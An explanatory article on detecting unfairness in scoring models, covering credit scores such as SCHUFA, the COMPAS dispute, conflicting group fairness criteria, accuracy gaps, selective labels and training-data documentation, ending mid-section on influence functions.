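# Global and local explanations as tools for finding unfairness in scoring models

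## What is a scoring model, and what does it mean to explain one?

A scoring model turns data about a person into a number that an organisation uses to rank people or make decisions about them. Banks score loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Courts in parts of the United States use scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which judges may consult when they set bail or pass sentence. A welfare agency can score benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent and investigate the highest-scoring claims first. Explaining such a model means describing how it produces its numbers, either in general or for one person. One reason to do this is to find out whether the model puts some people at an unfair disadvantage.

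The German credit agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Opening a bank account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check.

### From past cases to a decision

A developer builds a scoring model from past cases whose outcomes are known. For each case, the developer has a set of predictors, the model's input variables (such as income or the number of late payments), and a record of the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The developer then fits a formula that matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and machine learning*, describes the ideal result as a lookup table that gives, for every combination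 of predictor values, the share of people with those values who had the outcome. No real data set has enough cases to fill in such a table, so every actual model approximates it.

Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, show how a bank would build a scoring model. They used public data on 10,459 customers who had applied for a credit line secured on their home, with 23 predictors. The outcome was whether the customer had been more than 90 days overdue within 24 months. They set aside a quarter of the cases for testing. In the rest, they divided each predictor into a few classes and gave each class a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among customers with one outcome to its frequency among those with the other. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that adds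 up weighted predictors and converts the sum into a probability. Sixteen variables remained after selection.

The last step was to rescale the result into points. A score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1, and every additional 20 points double the odds, so 520 means 100 to 1 and 480 means 25 to 1. Building the model also involved human judgement. In the data, risk did not rise or fall steadily with the predictor "months since the most recent delinquency". The competition that supplied the data required a steady trend, so the developers merged two classes by hand.

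To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to set a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In a case study of American credit scores, Barocas and colleagues assume that a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. Such a lender breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is six in seven, about 86%, and loses money on average by lending to anyone below that. A lender with different costs would set a different cut-off on the same scores. In many settings the score is only one input to a person's judgement, as when a judge reads a risk assessment.

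Some scoring models are simple enough to check with pencil and paper. The credit score that SCHUFA introduced in 2026 runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA describes it as the sum of the points for twelve criteria. These include how long a person has lived at their current address and the age of their oldest bank account and credit card, and a record without payment defaults is worth up to 264 points, according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad.

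### A loan model small enough to follow by hand

An invented lender with an even simpler formula makes it possible to follow every calculation:

Score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands) + 15 × years at current address − 40 × late payments

The lender approves applicants who score 500 or more. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. Group membership is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment. The formula does not use group membership as an input.

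| | Income (thousands) | Years at address | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of group A | 35 | 8 | 0.5 | 540 |
| Mean of group B | 33 | 4 | 0.5 | 472 |
| Mean of all applicants | 34 | 6 | 0.5 | 506 |
| One applicant from group B | 36 | 3 | 0 | 489 |

Because the formula only multiplies values by fixed weights and adds the results, putting a group's mean values into it gives the group's mean score. For group A that is 300 + 140 + 120 − 20 = 540. The two groups' mean scores differ by 68 points. The applicant in the bottom row has a higher income than the average member of either group and has never paid late, but scores 300 + 144 + 45 = 489, so the lender refuses the loan.

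### Four senses of unfairness

Whether the lender has acted unfairly depends on how fairness is defined. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions. Barocas and colleagues reduce the definitions that compare groups to three. Other definitions compare individuals.

| Criterion | What has to be equal | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Approval rates | The lender approves the same percentage of A and of B |
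| Separation | Error rates | Among people who would repay, the lender refuses the same percentage of A and of B; among people who would default, it approves the same percentage of each |
| Sufficiency | The meaning of a score | Of the people who score 520, the same percentage of A and of B repay |
| Individual fairness | Treatment of similar people | Applicants with similar records get similar scores, whatever their group |

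Independence is also called statistical parity or demographic parity. Applied to the score itself, it requires the same distribution of scores in both groups, so the 68-point difference between the means shows that the loan formula violates it. Independence is convenient because an auditor can check it without knowing who repaid, but it can hide careless treatment. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires the same share of two groups but selects diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits do worse, and their group acquires an undeserved bad record.

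Separation, or equalized odds, requires the model's error rates to be the same in both groups. For example, people who would have repaid a loan must be refused equally often in each group. The usual objection is that when the outcome is more common in one group, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match makes predictions worse for some people than they need to be. Another worry is that if the recorded outcome reflects past injustice, it is a poor standard for judging who deserved what.

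Sufficiency means that a lender who sees a score learns nothing more about the chance of repayment from knowing the applicant's group. A closely related condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that of the people in each group to whom the model assigns a 70% probability of an outcome, 70% have that outcome. Ordinary model fitting often produces this calibration, so a model can have it even if its developers paid no attention to fairness. When Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from census data for three American states, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women.

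Individual fairness asks for like treatment of like people. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, write it as a formula:

d₁(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) ≤ d₂(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d₁ measures how far apart two people's scores are, and d₂ measures how different the people are. Whether a model counts as fair depends on d₂, which the formula does not define. The invented lender always gives identical scores to applicants with identical entries, so it is fair on a narrow reading. But suppose time at an address should not count when we judge whether two borrowers are alike. Then the refused applicant has a twin in group A with the same income, no late payments and eight years at the address. The twin scores 564, 75 points more, and gets the loan.

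### Why the group criteria conflict

A scoring model generally cannot meet all three group criteria at once if the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. An imaginary model applied to 1,000 people from each group could look even-handed because, in both groups, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. Among the Black defendants, it flags 306 of the 510 who will reoffend. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 204 of the 490 who will not reoffend, or 42%. Among the white defendants, it flags 234 of the 390 who will reoffend and 156 of the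 610 who will not, or 26%. Black defendants who will not reoffend are therefore more likely to be flagged than white defendants who will not, although nobody designed the model to work that way.

Chouldechova puts the relation in one line:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

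In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result that covers scores as well as yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

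Let y be the average score of people with the outcome, and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, but p/(1 − p) differs between groups when their base rates differ. The equation can then hold for both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that data can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results apply whether a computer or a panel of experts assigns the scores.

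Independence conflicts with the other two criteria for similar reasons. If every score implies the same repayment rate in both groups, and both groups have the same spread of scores, then their overall repayment rates must be equal. So independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. Separation requires repayers to have the same spread of scores in both groups, and defaulters likewise. Groups with different base rates combine these two spreads in different proportions, so their overall spreads can match only if repayers and defaulters have the same spread, in which case the score carries no information about repayment.

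Almost any useful score will violate some fairness criterion, so finding one violation does not show that a model has a repairable defect. Someone has to choose which criterion matters for a given decision. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) treats this as a choice between ethical values, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion.

The criteria are also limited because they measure a gap without identifying its cause, which is why explanations are needed. Barocas and colleagues point out that a difference in approval rates may come from a decision-maker's spite or from an inequality in society that existed before anyone applied. The percentages can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what went into the scores.

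### Protected attributes and proxies

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Leaving these protected attributes out of a model, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, often fails to prevent discrimination because other predictors can act as proxies. A proxy carries information about a protected attribute, so a model that uses it can score groups differently without containing the attribute itself. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of zip codes, which can stand in for race, and keywords in a résumé, which can stand in for gender.

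Several variables can together act as a proxy for a protected attribute, even if each is only weakly correlated with it. Barocas and colleagues mention that visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such hints, which together allow an accurate guess. With enough predictors, deleting the protected attribute leaves the model practically unchanged, because the fitting procedure recovers the same information from the remaining variables.

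Szepannek and Lübke built a deliberately extreme case by adding an artificial gender to a well-known set of German credit records. They labelled people with a checking account balance of zero or more as women, and people with an overdrawn account or no account as men. About 12% of these women and about 43% of these men had defaulted. The scorecard used account status, so it was unfair even though it did not use gender. Szepannek and Lübke then weakened the link between gender and account status step by step by switching some of the gender labels at random. They also tried a correction that removes from each predictor the part that gender can account for. It removed the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, except where the link between gender and the predictors was very strong.

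A proxy for group membership often also predicts the outcome, and the two roles can be hard to separate. For example, the invented lender uses "years at address", which averages four years in group B and eight in group A. The variable therefore carries information about group, and it may also help predict repayment.

The same question has come up over the SCHUFA score. The company says that age, origin, sex and name are not among its criteria, according to Biallo, a German consumer-finance publication. But a 22-year-old cannot have held a credit card for 15 years and is unlikely to have spent long at an address of their own. One 22-year-old complained to a consumer advice centre that the score counted the ordinary circumstances of his age as risk factors. vzbv, which collected this and similar complaints between March and May 2026, suspects that young people are particularly affected. It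 also warns that the advice centres picked out striking cases, which don't show how common the problem is. The complaints also don't show whether people with short histories default more often. If they do, the score could satisfy sufficiency but violate independence.

### Global and local explanations

Explanations of a scoring model can be global or local. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, covering its accuracy, its training data, and how important each predictor is to its scores in general. A local explanation concerns one score or decision. It names the predictors that influenced that result, or it shows how the most similar people, called neighbouring cases, fared.

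For the invented lender, a global explanation would include the formula, its error rates in groups A and B, and a description of the past borrowers whose records were used to build it. A local explanation for the refused applicant might point to the three years at the address, or show what the lender decided about other people with an income near 36,000 and no late payments. *Making Fair ML Software using Trustworthy Explanation* (2020) takes the second approach and prints the five most similar records next to the case in question.

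Bücker and colleagues assign the search for systematic discrimination to global explanations and the justification of single credit decisions to local ones. *Explaining Models* (2019), an experiment on how people judge the fairness of a recidivism model, similarly hypothesizes that local explanations should be better at exposing cases that the model treats differently from others, because they concentrate on a particular case. Explanations also differ within each kind. According to *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021), an explanation in terms of predictors can show which predictors are associated with a bias, but not why the model has it. Finding the reason requires tracing the bias back to the training data.

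In the SCHUFA dispute, the list of criteria and points is a global explanation of the new score, and in principle anyone can use it to add up their own points. Some of the people who complained to the advice centres wanted a local explanation of why their own rating had dropped, but vzbv records that they received general remarks about the procedure. A global explanation also covers only the model it describes. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found SCHUFA using other models besides the published one, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA has defended itself against the charge that it is less open than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

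### Explaining a model from the outside

Anyone can understand the loan formula by reading its weights. Models with hundreds of interacting predictors cannot be understood this way, so researchers have developed post hoc methods, which produce an explanation after training without changing the model. Fragkathoulas and colleagues sort these methods by the access they need. Some require access to the full inner workings of the model, while others need only black-box access, which is the ability to feed in data and read the scores.

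A method is model-agnostic if it works on many types of model without relying on their internal structure. Most black-box methods are model-agnostic. Someone who could not see the lender's formula might submit the same application twice, with three years at the address and then with four, and find that the score rises by 15 points. The same test would work on a neural network, but the extra year might add 15 points for one applicant and nothing for another, so a finding about one person would not carry over to the next. More elaborate methods, such as those that use Shapley values, change many predictors in many combinations and average the results.

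Working from outside the model lets an auditor compare models of different types, or examine a model when the company will not share its code. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that post hoc methods with black-box access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair.

### Development and operation

What someone can explain about a scoring model depends on their role and when they ask. During development, the model does not yet affect anybody, and its developers can still change the predictors, weights or cut-off. They have the training data and test cases with known outcomes. In operation, the model scores new people, whose outcomes will become known later, if at all. In the life cycle Bücker and colleagues describe, developers work at the start, auditors come in once the model exists, and periodic monitoring follows for as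 long as the bank uses it.

The customer becomes involved only once the model is in use, and usually knows only one score and one decision. How much more the customer may demand to know depends partly on the law, and in Germany the question is still open. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations of its scores back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

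## What does a model's accuracy reveal about fairness?

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, is one of the first things a global explanation reports. A single accuracy figure for everyone can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that the invented lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each group and, for now, that it knows who would repay. In each group, 600 people would repay and 400 would default.

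| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 500 | 270 |
| Approved, would default | 210 | 80 |
| Refused, would repay | 100 | 330 |
| Refused, would default | 190 | 320 |

A decision is correct when the model approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The model makes 690 correct decisions in group A and 590 in group B, so its accuracy is 69% in A, 59% in B and 64% overall. If group B made up only a tenth of all applicants, overall accuracy would be 68%, and the lower accuracy in B would hardly affect it.

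### Two kinds of mistake

The ten-point gap in accuracy understates how differently the model treats the two groups. Accuracy counts refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default as equal mistakes, but the first denies an applicant a loan and the second loses the lender money. Two other rates measure these mistakes separately. The true positive rate, the share of repayers the model approves, is 83% in group A (500 of 600) and 45% in group B (270 of 600). The false positive rate, the share of defaulters it approves, is 53% in A and 20% in B. About two thirds of the mistakes in A are loans to people who default, while four fifths of those in B are refusals of people who would have repaid. Unequal base rates can't explain this difference, because 60% of each group would repay.

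Accuracy is even less informative when one outcome is rare, as default usually is. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses a public data set of 300,000 borrowers, 93.3% of whom did not default. A model that approved all of them would be 93.3% accurate but useless, because it would identify none of the borrowers who defaulted.

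Some gaps are also due to chance, so *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, recommends reporting confidence intervals for fairness measures. For the loan model, the 95% interval for the accuracy gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. With 50 applicants per group instead of 1,000, the same percentages would give an interval from about −9 to 29 points, and the lender could not rule out that the model is equally accurate for both groups.

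### Calibration and AUC

Accuracy and the two error rates depend on where the lender sets the cut-off. Calibration and AUC are measures of the scores themselves.

To check calibration by group, an auditor sorts people into bands by score and compares how often the outcome occurred in each band. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, made this comparison for men and women using Broward County data on COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10. Among people who scored seven, more than 60% of men reoffended, compared with fewer than half of women. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treated all sevens alike would be too harsh on women, and the remedy in this case is to include sex as an input to the model. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for women and men.

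Good calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness, though. If the lender gave all 1,000 members of group B the same score, a 60% chance of repayment, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the group do repay. But a cut-off of 65% would shut out the whole group, including its 600 repayers. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank that scores people by zip code alone, ignoring their income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy applicants from minority areas.

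AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lenders like AUC because it does not depend on a cut-off and works better than accuracy when one outcome is rare.

An auditor who calculates AUC separately for each group learns whether the model ranks people equally well within A and within B. This would have exposed the lender who gave everyone in B the same score, because the AUC in B would be 0.5. But it would not show that the model scores a whole group too low. If the lender subtracted 50 points from every score in B, the order within the group and the AUC would stay the same, but more of its members would fall below the cut-off. A similar problem arises in the loan example, where the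 decision is yes or no. The AUC for such a decision is the average of the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters refused. That average is 0.65 in A and 0.63 in B, even though repayers in A are nearly twice as likely to get a loan.

### The refused applicants

A real lender could not draw up the table at the start of this section, because it finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. It could fill in the first two rows, but it would never learn how the refused applicants divide between the last two. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) lists it among the ways in which credit data can make a model unfair, since the borrowers with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population.

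| Measure | Group A | Group B | Can the lender observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 71% | 35% | Yes |
| Repayment among approved applicants | 70% | 77% | Yes |
| Accuracy | 69% | 59% | No |
| Share of repayers approved | 83% | 45% | No |
| Share of defaulters approved | 53% | 20% | No |

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction between approval rates, which can be compared directly because they do not depend on repayment, and measures that do depend on repayment, which require filling in the missing outcomes.

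Because the lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, it can only calculate a range for the share of repayers the model approved. In group B, 270 approved applicants repaid and 650 applicants were refused. The model therefore approved between 29% of the group's repayers, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, and 100%, if none would have. The same reasoning gives a range of 63% to 100% for group A. These ranges overlap, so the lender's records cannot establish that the model treats repayers in the two groups differently, although in the example it treats them very differently.

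Rejected applicants can far outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the American online lender LendingClub, which in 2012 issued 53,367 of the loans in the data and rejected 337,277 applications. Repayment is therefore unknown for 86% of these applicants.

Lenders can try to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. This works best where some similar people did get loans. In the LendingClub data, 46% of the applications had a credit score below 660, and none of them led to a loan, so any estimate for this group is an extrapolation from people with better scores. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that the people most likely to be missing, those without a bank account or a credit history, tend to come from disadvantaged groups, and that a model built on past borrowers represents them poorly.

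### Does a higher repayment rate reveal a stricter bar?

The lender can at least see that approved borrowers in group B repay more often than those in group A, 77% against 70%. The economist Gary Becker argued that a pattern like this is a sign of discrimination. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain his reasoning in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. If the lender holds everyone to the same standard, approved borrowers from each group should repay at the same rate, even if one group is less creditworthy on average. If borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender has probably accepted only exceptionally good applicants from that group.

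The weakness of this outcome test is that the repayment rate is an average over everyone the lender approves, whereas the standard concerns the people who only just qualify. Two different situations could produce the loan example's figures:

| | Chances of repayment in group A | Chances of repayment in group B | Whom the lender approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter bar for B | 350 people at 77%, 360 at 64%, 290 at 34% | The same as in A | In A, the people at 77% and 64%; in B, only those at 77% |
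| Same bar for both | 710 people at 70%, 290 at 34% | 350 people at 77%, 650 at 51% | Everyone with a chance of at least 60% |

In the first situation, the lender refuses 360 people in group B who are just as likely to repay as people it approves in group A. This could happen even with a score cut-off of 500 for everybody, because the formula awards points for years at an address, and members of group B might lose those points without being any less likely to repay. In the second situation, the lender holds every applicant to the same standard. Both situations produce the same counts in all four rows of the original table, so even a lender who knew whether the refused applicants would have repaid could not use those counts to distinguish the two.

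Simoiu and colleagues use police searches to illustrate the problem. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search every driver with at least a 10% chance apply the same standard to both groups, but they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

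Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, made the test of comparing repayment rates more reliable by also comparing approval rates. They proved that if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the lender must be holding it to a stricter standard, provided that the group's share of applicants only rises or only falls as the chance of repayment increases. Roughly, this condition means that good and bad risks are equally hard to tell apart in both groups.

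Group B has the lower approval rate and the higher repayment rate, but the condition fails in the same-bar situation, where the people at 34% are all from A, those at 51% all from B, those at 70% all from A and those at 77% all from B. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data from an online lending platform, law school admissions, COMPAS and police stops, and it held approximately in all four. However, they had to estimate the risks, and their loan data also showed repayment only for people who had received a loan. The combined pattern is therefore good evidence of a stricter bar, but not proof.

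The same-bar situation may also be unfair. The lender refuses 650 people in group B who all appear to have a 51% chance of repaying, and half of them would have repaid. Better information might have distinguished them from those who would not. Gaebler and Goel note that when the condition fails, one might ask whether the decision-maker is ignoring useful facts about one group, as lenders did when redlining.

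### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about accuracy by group began in 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by ProPublica, an American news organisation. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its error analysis covered 7,214 defendants and treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A positive here is a high-risk flag, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in lending a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

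| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The score was nearly as accurate for Black defendants as for white defendants, but it made different kinds of errors for each group. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

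Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, objected that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong measures, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. It argued that the right test was whether a flag meant the same thing for both races. COMPAS did well by that standard, as the last row of the table shows. Both sides' figures were correct, as Chouldechova's equation would lead us to expect when base rates differ.

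Corbett-Davies and Goel side mostly with the company on the choice of measure. They raise the usual objection to separation, that forcing error rates to match makes predictions worse. To show this, they estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending and imagined that courts detained everyone above 25%. The AUC was about the same for Black defendants (0.76) as for white ones (0.75), but Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They then made the estimates for Black defendants less accurate by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. At that point, which Black defendants were detained depended largely on chance rather than on their risk.

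This is a strong objection to treating equal false positive rates as a goal in themselves, but a weaker defence of COMPAS, because it relies on arrests as a measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, a fault in the data that no comparison of error rates can detect. The figures also need some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data sets. Many researchers have since reused these data sets, including for experiments on whether readers notice unfairness.

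### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

The COMPAS dispute was about which accuracy figures should be equal. A model can also pass the test its developers chose and still be unfair because it was built to predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found such a case in a commercial score that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme.

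The score did not use race, and it predicted medical costs about equally well for both groups. Around the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

But the programme was supposed to find people with complex health needs, while the score predicted spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore made Black patients look healthier than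 they were.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the predicted outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But overall, each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well, so performance measures showed little of how much the choice of outcome would change who got help.

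Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the problem because they had the score's inputs, its target and separate health records. Most outsiders have none of these. It is therefore worth asking what a scoring model's accuracy figure measures before comparing it across groups.

### More accuracy and a wider gap

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), Alcarva tested whether better models narrow the gap between groups, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Of these cases, 15.2% ended in default within a year. None of the models used sensitive attributes. Alcarva compared the approval rate of a disadvantaged subgroup, defined by ethnic and socioeconomic characteristics, with that of other applicants.

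| Model | AUC | Subgroup's approval rate divided by that of others |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

The neural network ranked borrowers better than the logistic regression, but the subgroup's relative chance of approval was lower. American guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb that Hurlin and colleagues mention as a common yardstick. Both models' ratios are below 0.8. Among people who would repay, the logistic regression also approved those in the subgroup less often than others, by 16.5 percentage points.

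A model could be accurate without such a wide gap. Alcarva also tried adversarial debiasing, a training method that penalises a model if a second model can predict people's group from its output. This raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, making the model both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the plain logistic regression. The results come from one lender, so they do not show that neural networks widen approval gaps in general. However, Hurlin and colleagues cite a study of American mortgages in which machine learning widened the gap between the interest rates of white and Asian borrowers and those of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

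Figures like Alcarva's can show that refusals, and mistaken refusals in particular, are more common in one group, but not why. The neural network may have found real differences in risk that the simpler model missed, or it may have combined harmless-looking predictors into a proxy for group membership. The AUC could rise in either case. Chhun and colleagues add that whether a disparity is discrimination depends on a judgement about what is justified in the circumstances. Making that judgement requires knowing what data the model learned from and which predictors it relies on.

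## What does the training data reveal?

Suppose the invented lender fitted its formula to 1,000 loans it made in 2016. Whether the formula is fair to today's applicants depends partly on how those records came about. The table lists what a description of the training data should cover, with an invented answer for each item and the problem that answer would expose.

| Item | The lender's answer | Fairness problem |
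|---|---|---|
| Where the cases came from | Branch managers decided who got a loan and were stricter with group B | Biased sampling: the borrowers from B are not typical of the people from B who apply |
| Who is missing | There are 900 borrowers from A and only 100 from B | Thin coverage: the model has little evidence about B |
| How staff recorded outcomes | A loan counted as a default once staff called in a debt collector, which they did sooner for borrowers from B | Biased labels: the same late payment is a default in B but not in A |
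| Which values are missing | Staff entered 0 years at the address for people who had moved from abroad, most of them in B | Thin records: a gap in the paperwork costs people points |
| What period the data covers | 2016, when tenants moved less often than they do now | Outdated population: a short stay at an address may no longer indicate risk |

Small groups cause problems in training as well as in testing, because chance has more effect on what the model learns about them, even if every record is correct. Model fitting also minimises average error over all records, so a pattern that holds in group A can outweigh a different pattern in group B.

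Biased labels are harder to detect. Collecting more loan records would not correct them, and testing the model on held-back cases would not reveal them, because the labels on those cases have the same bias. A label can also be accurate but unsuitable, like the medical costs used to measure illness in the health score.

### Datasheets for datasets

Training data is usually documented in a datasheet, a format that *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records answers to a list of questions about a data set. These include whether the data set is a sample of something larger, how its creators checked that the sample is representative, and what information is missing from individual records and why. They also include which subpopulations the data identifies, how many people belong to each, and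 whether the period of collection matches the period the data describes.

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also want people to write datasheets by hand, partly to make the creators of a data set think about problems while they can still change how they collect the data. An auditor still has to check a datasheet against the records, because it is not meant as proof of what the data set contains.

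Many data sets lack even this much documentation. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined the download pages of 100 popular data sets from four public repositories. Half of the pages mentioned missing values, 39% described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and 19% gave the period of collection. Only 2% named uses for which the data was unsuitable. The study did not check whether the information was correct, and it did not cover the private data that banks and public agencies use.

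Fairness research itself often uses old data. The German credit records used in many experiments list savings in Deutsche Marks, which Germany replaced with the euro in 2002. The records are useful for comparing methods, but a lender could not assume they describe today's loan applicants.

### Comparing outcomes by group

Someone who has the training data can compare the groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group with the favourable label. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) reports these rates for several standard data sets. In the German credit data, 74% of people aged 45 or over are labelled "good risk", compared with 64% of younger people. In Adult, a set of American census records, 31% of men and 11% of women have an income above $50,000. A reasonably accurate model trained on either data set will tend to reproduce these differences.

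A difference in base rates may reflect real circumstances or a fault in the records, and the Adult dataset contains both kinds of difference. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* points out that the dataset gives household income for married people, and it includes more married men than married women. Some men therefore appear to earn more than they do, and a model trained on the data learns to associate high income with being a married man.

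Differences can also be concentrated in a small part of the data. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) presents a system that searches for the subpopulations in which two groups differ most and for factors that cause the difference there. This helps explain a disparity in the data, but a model may learn only some of the data's patterns, so a developer has to take the model into account to find out which records produced a gap in the scores.

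### Tracing a gap to one record

The most direct method is to delete a record, fit the model again and see how much the gap changes. For the lender's data, this would mean fitting 1,000 models. An influence function estimates the results without any refitting:

ΔG ≈ (1/n) × ∇G(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

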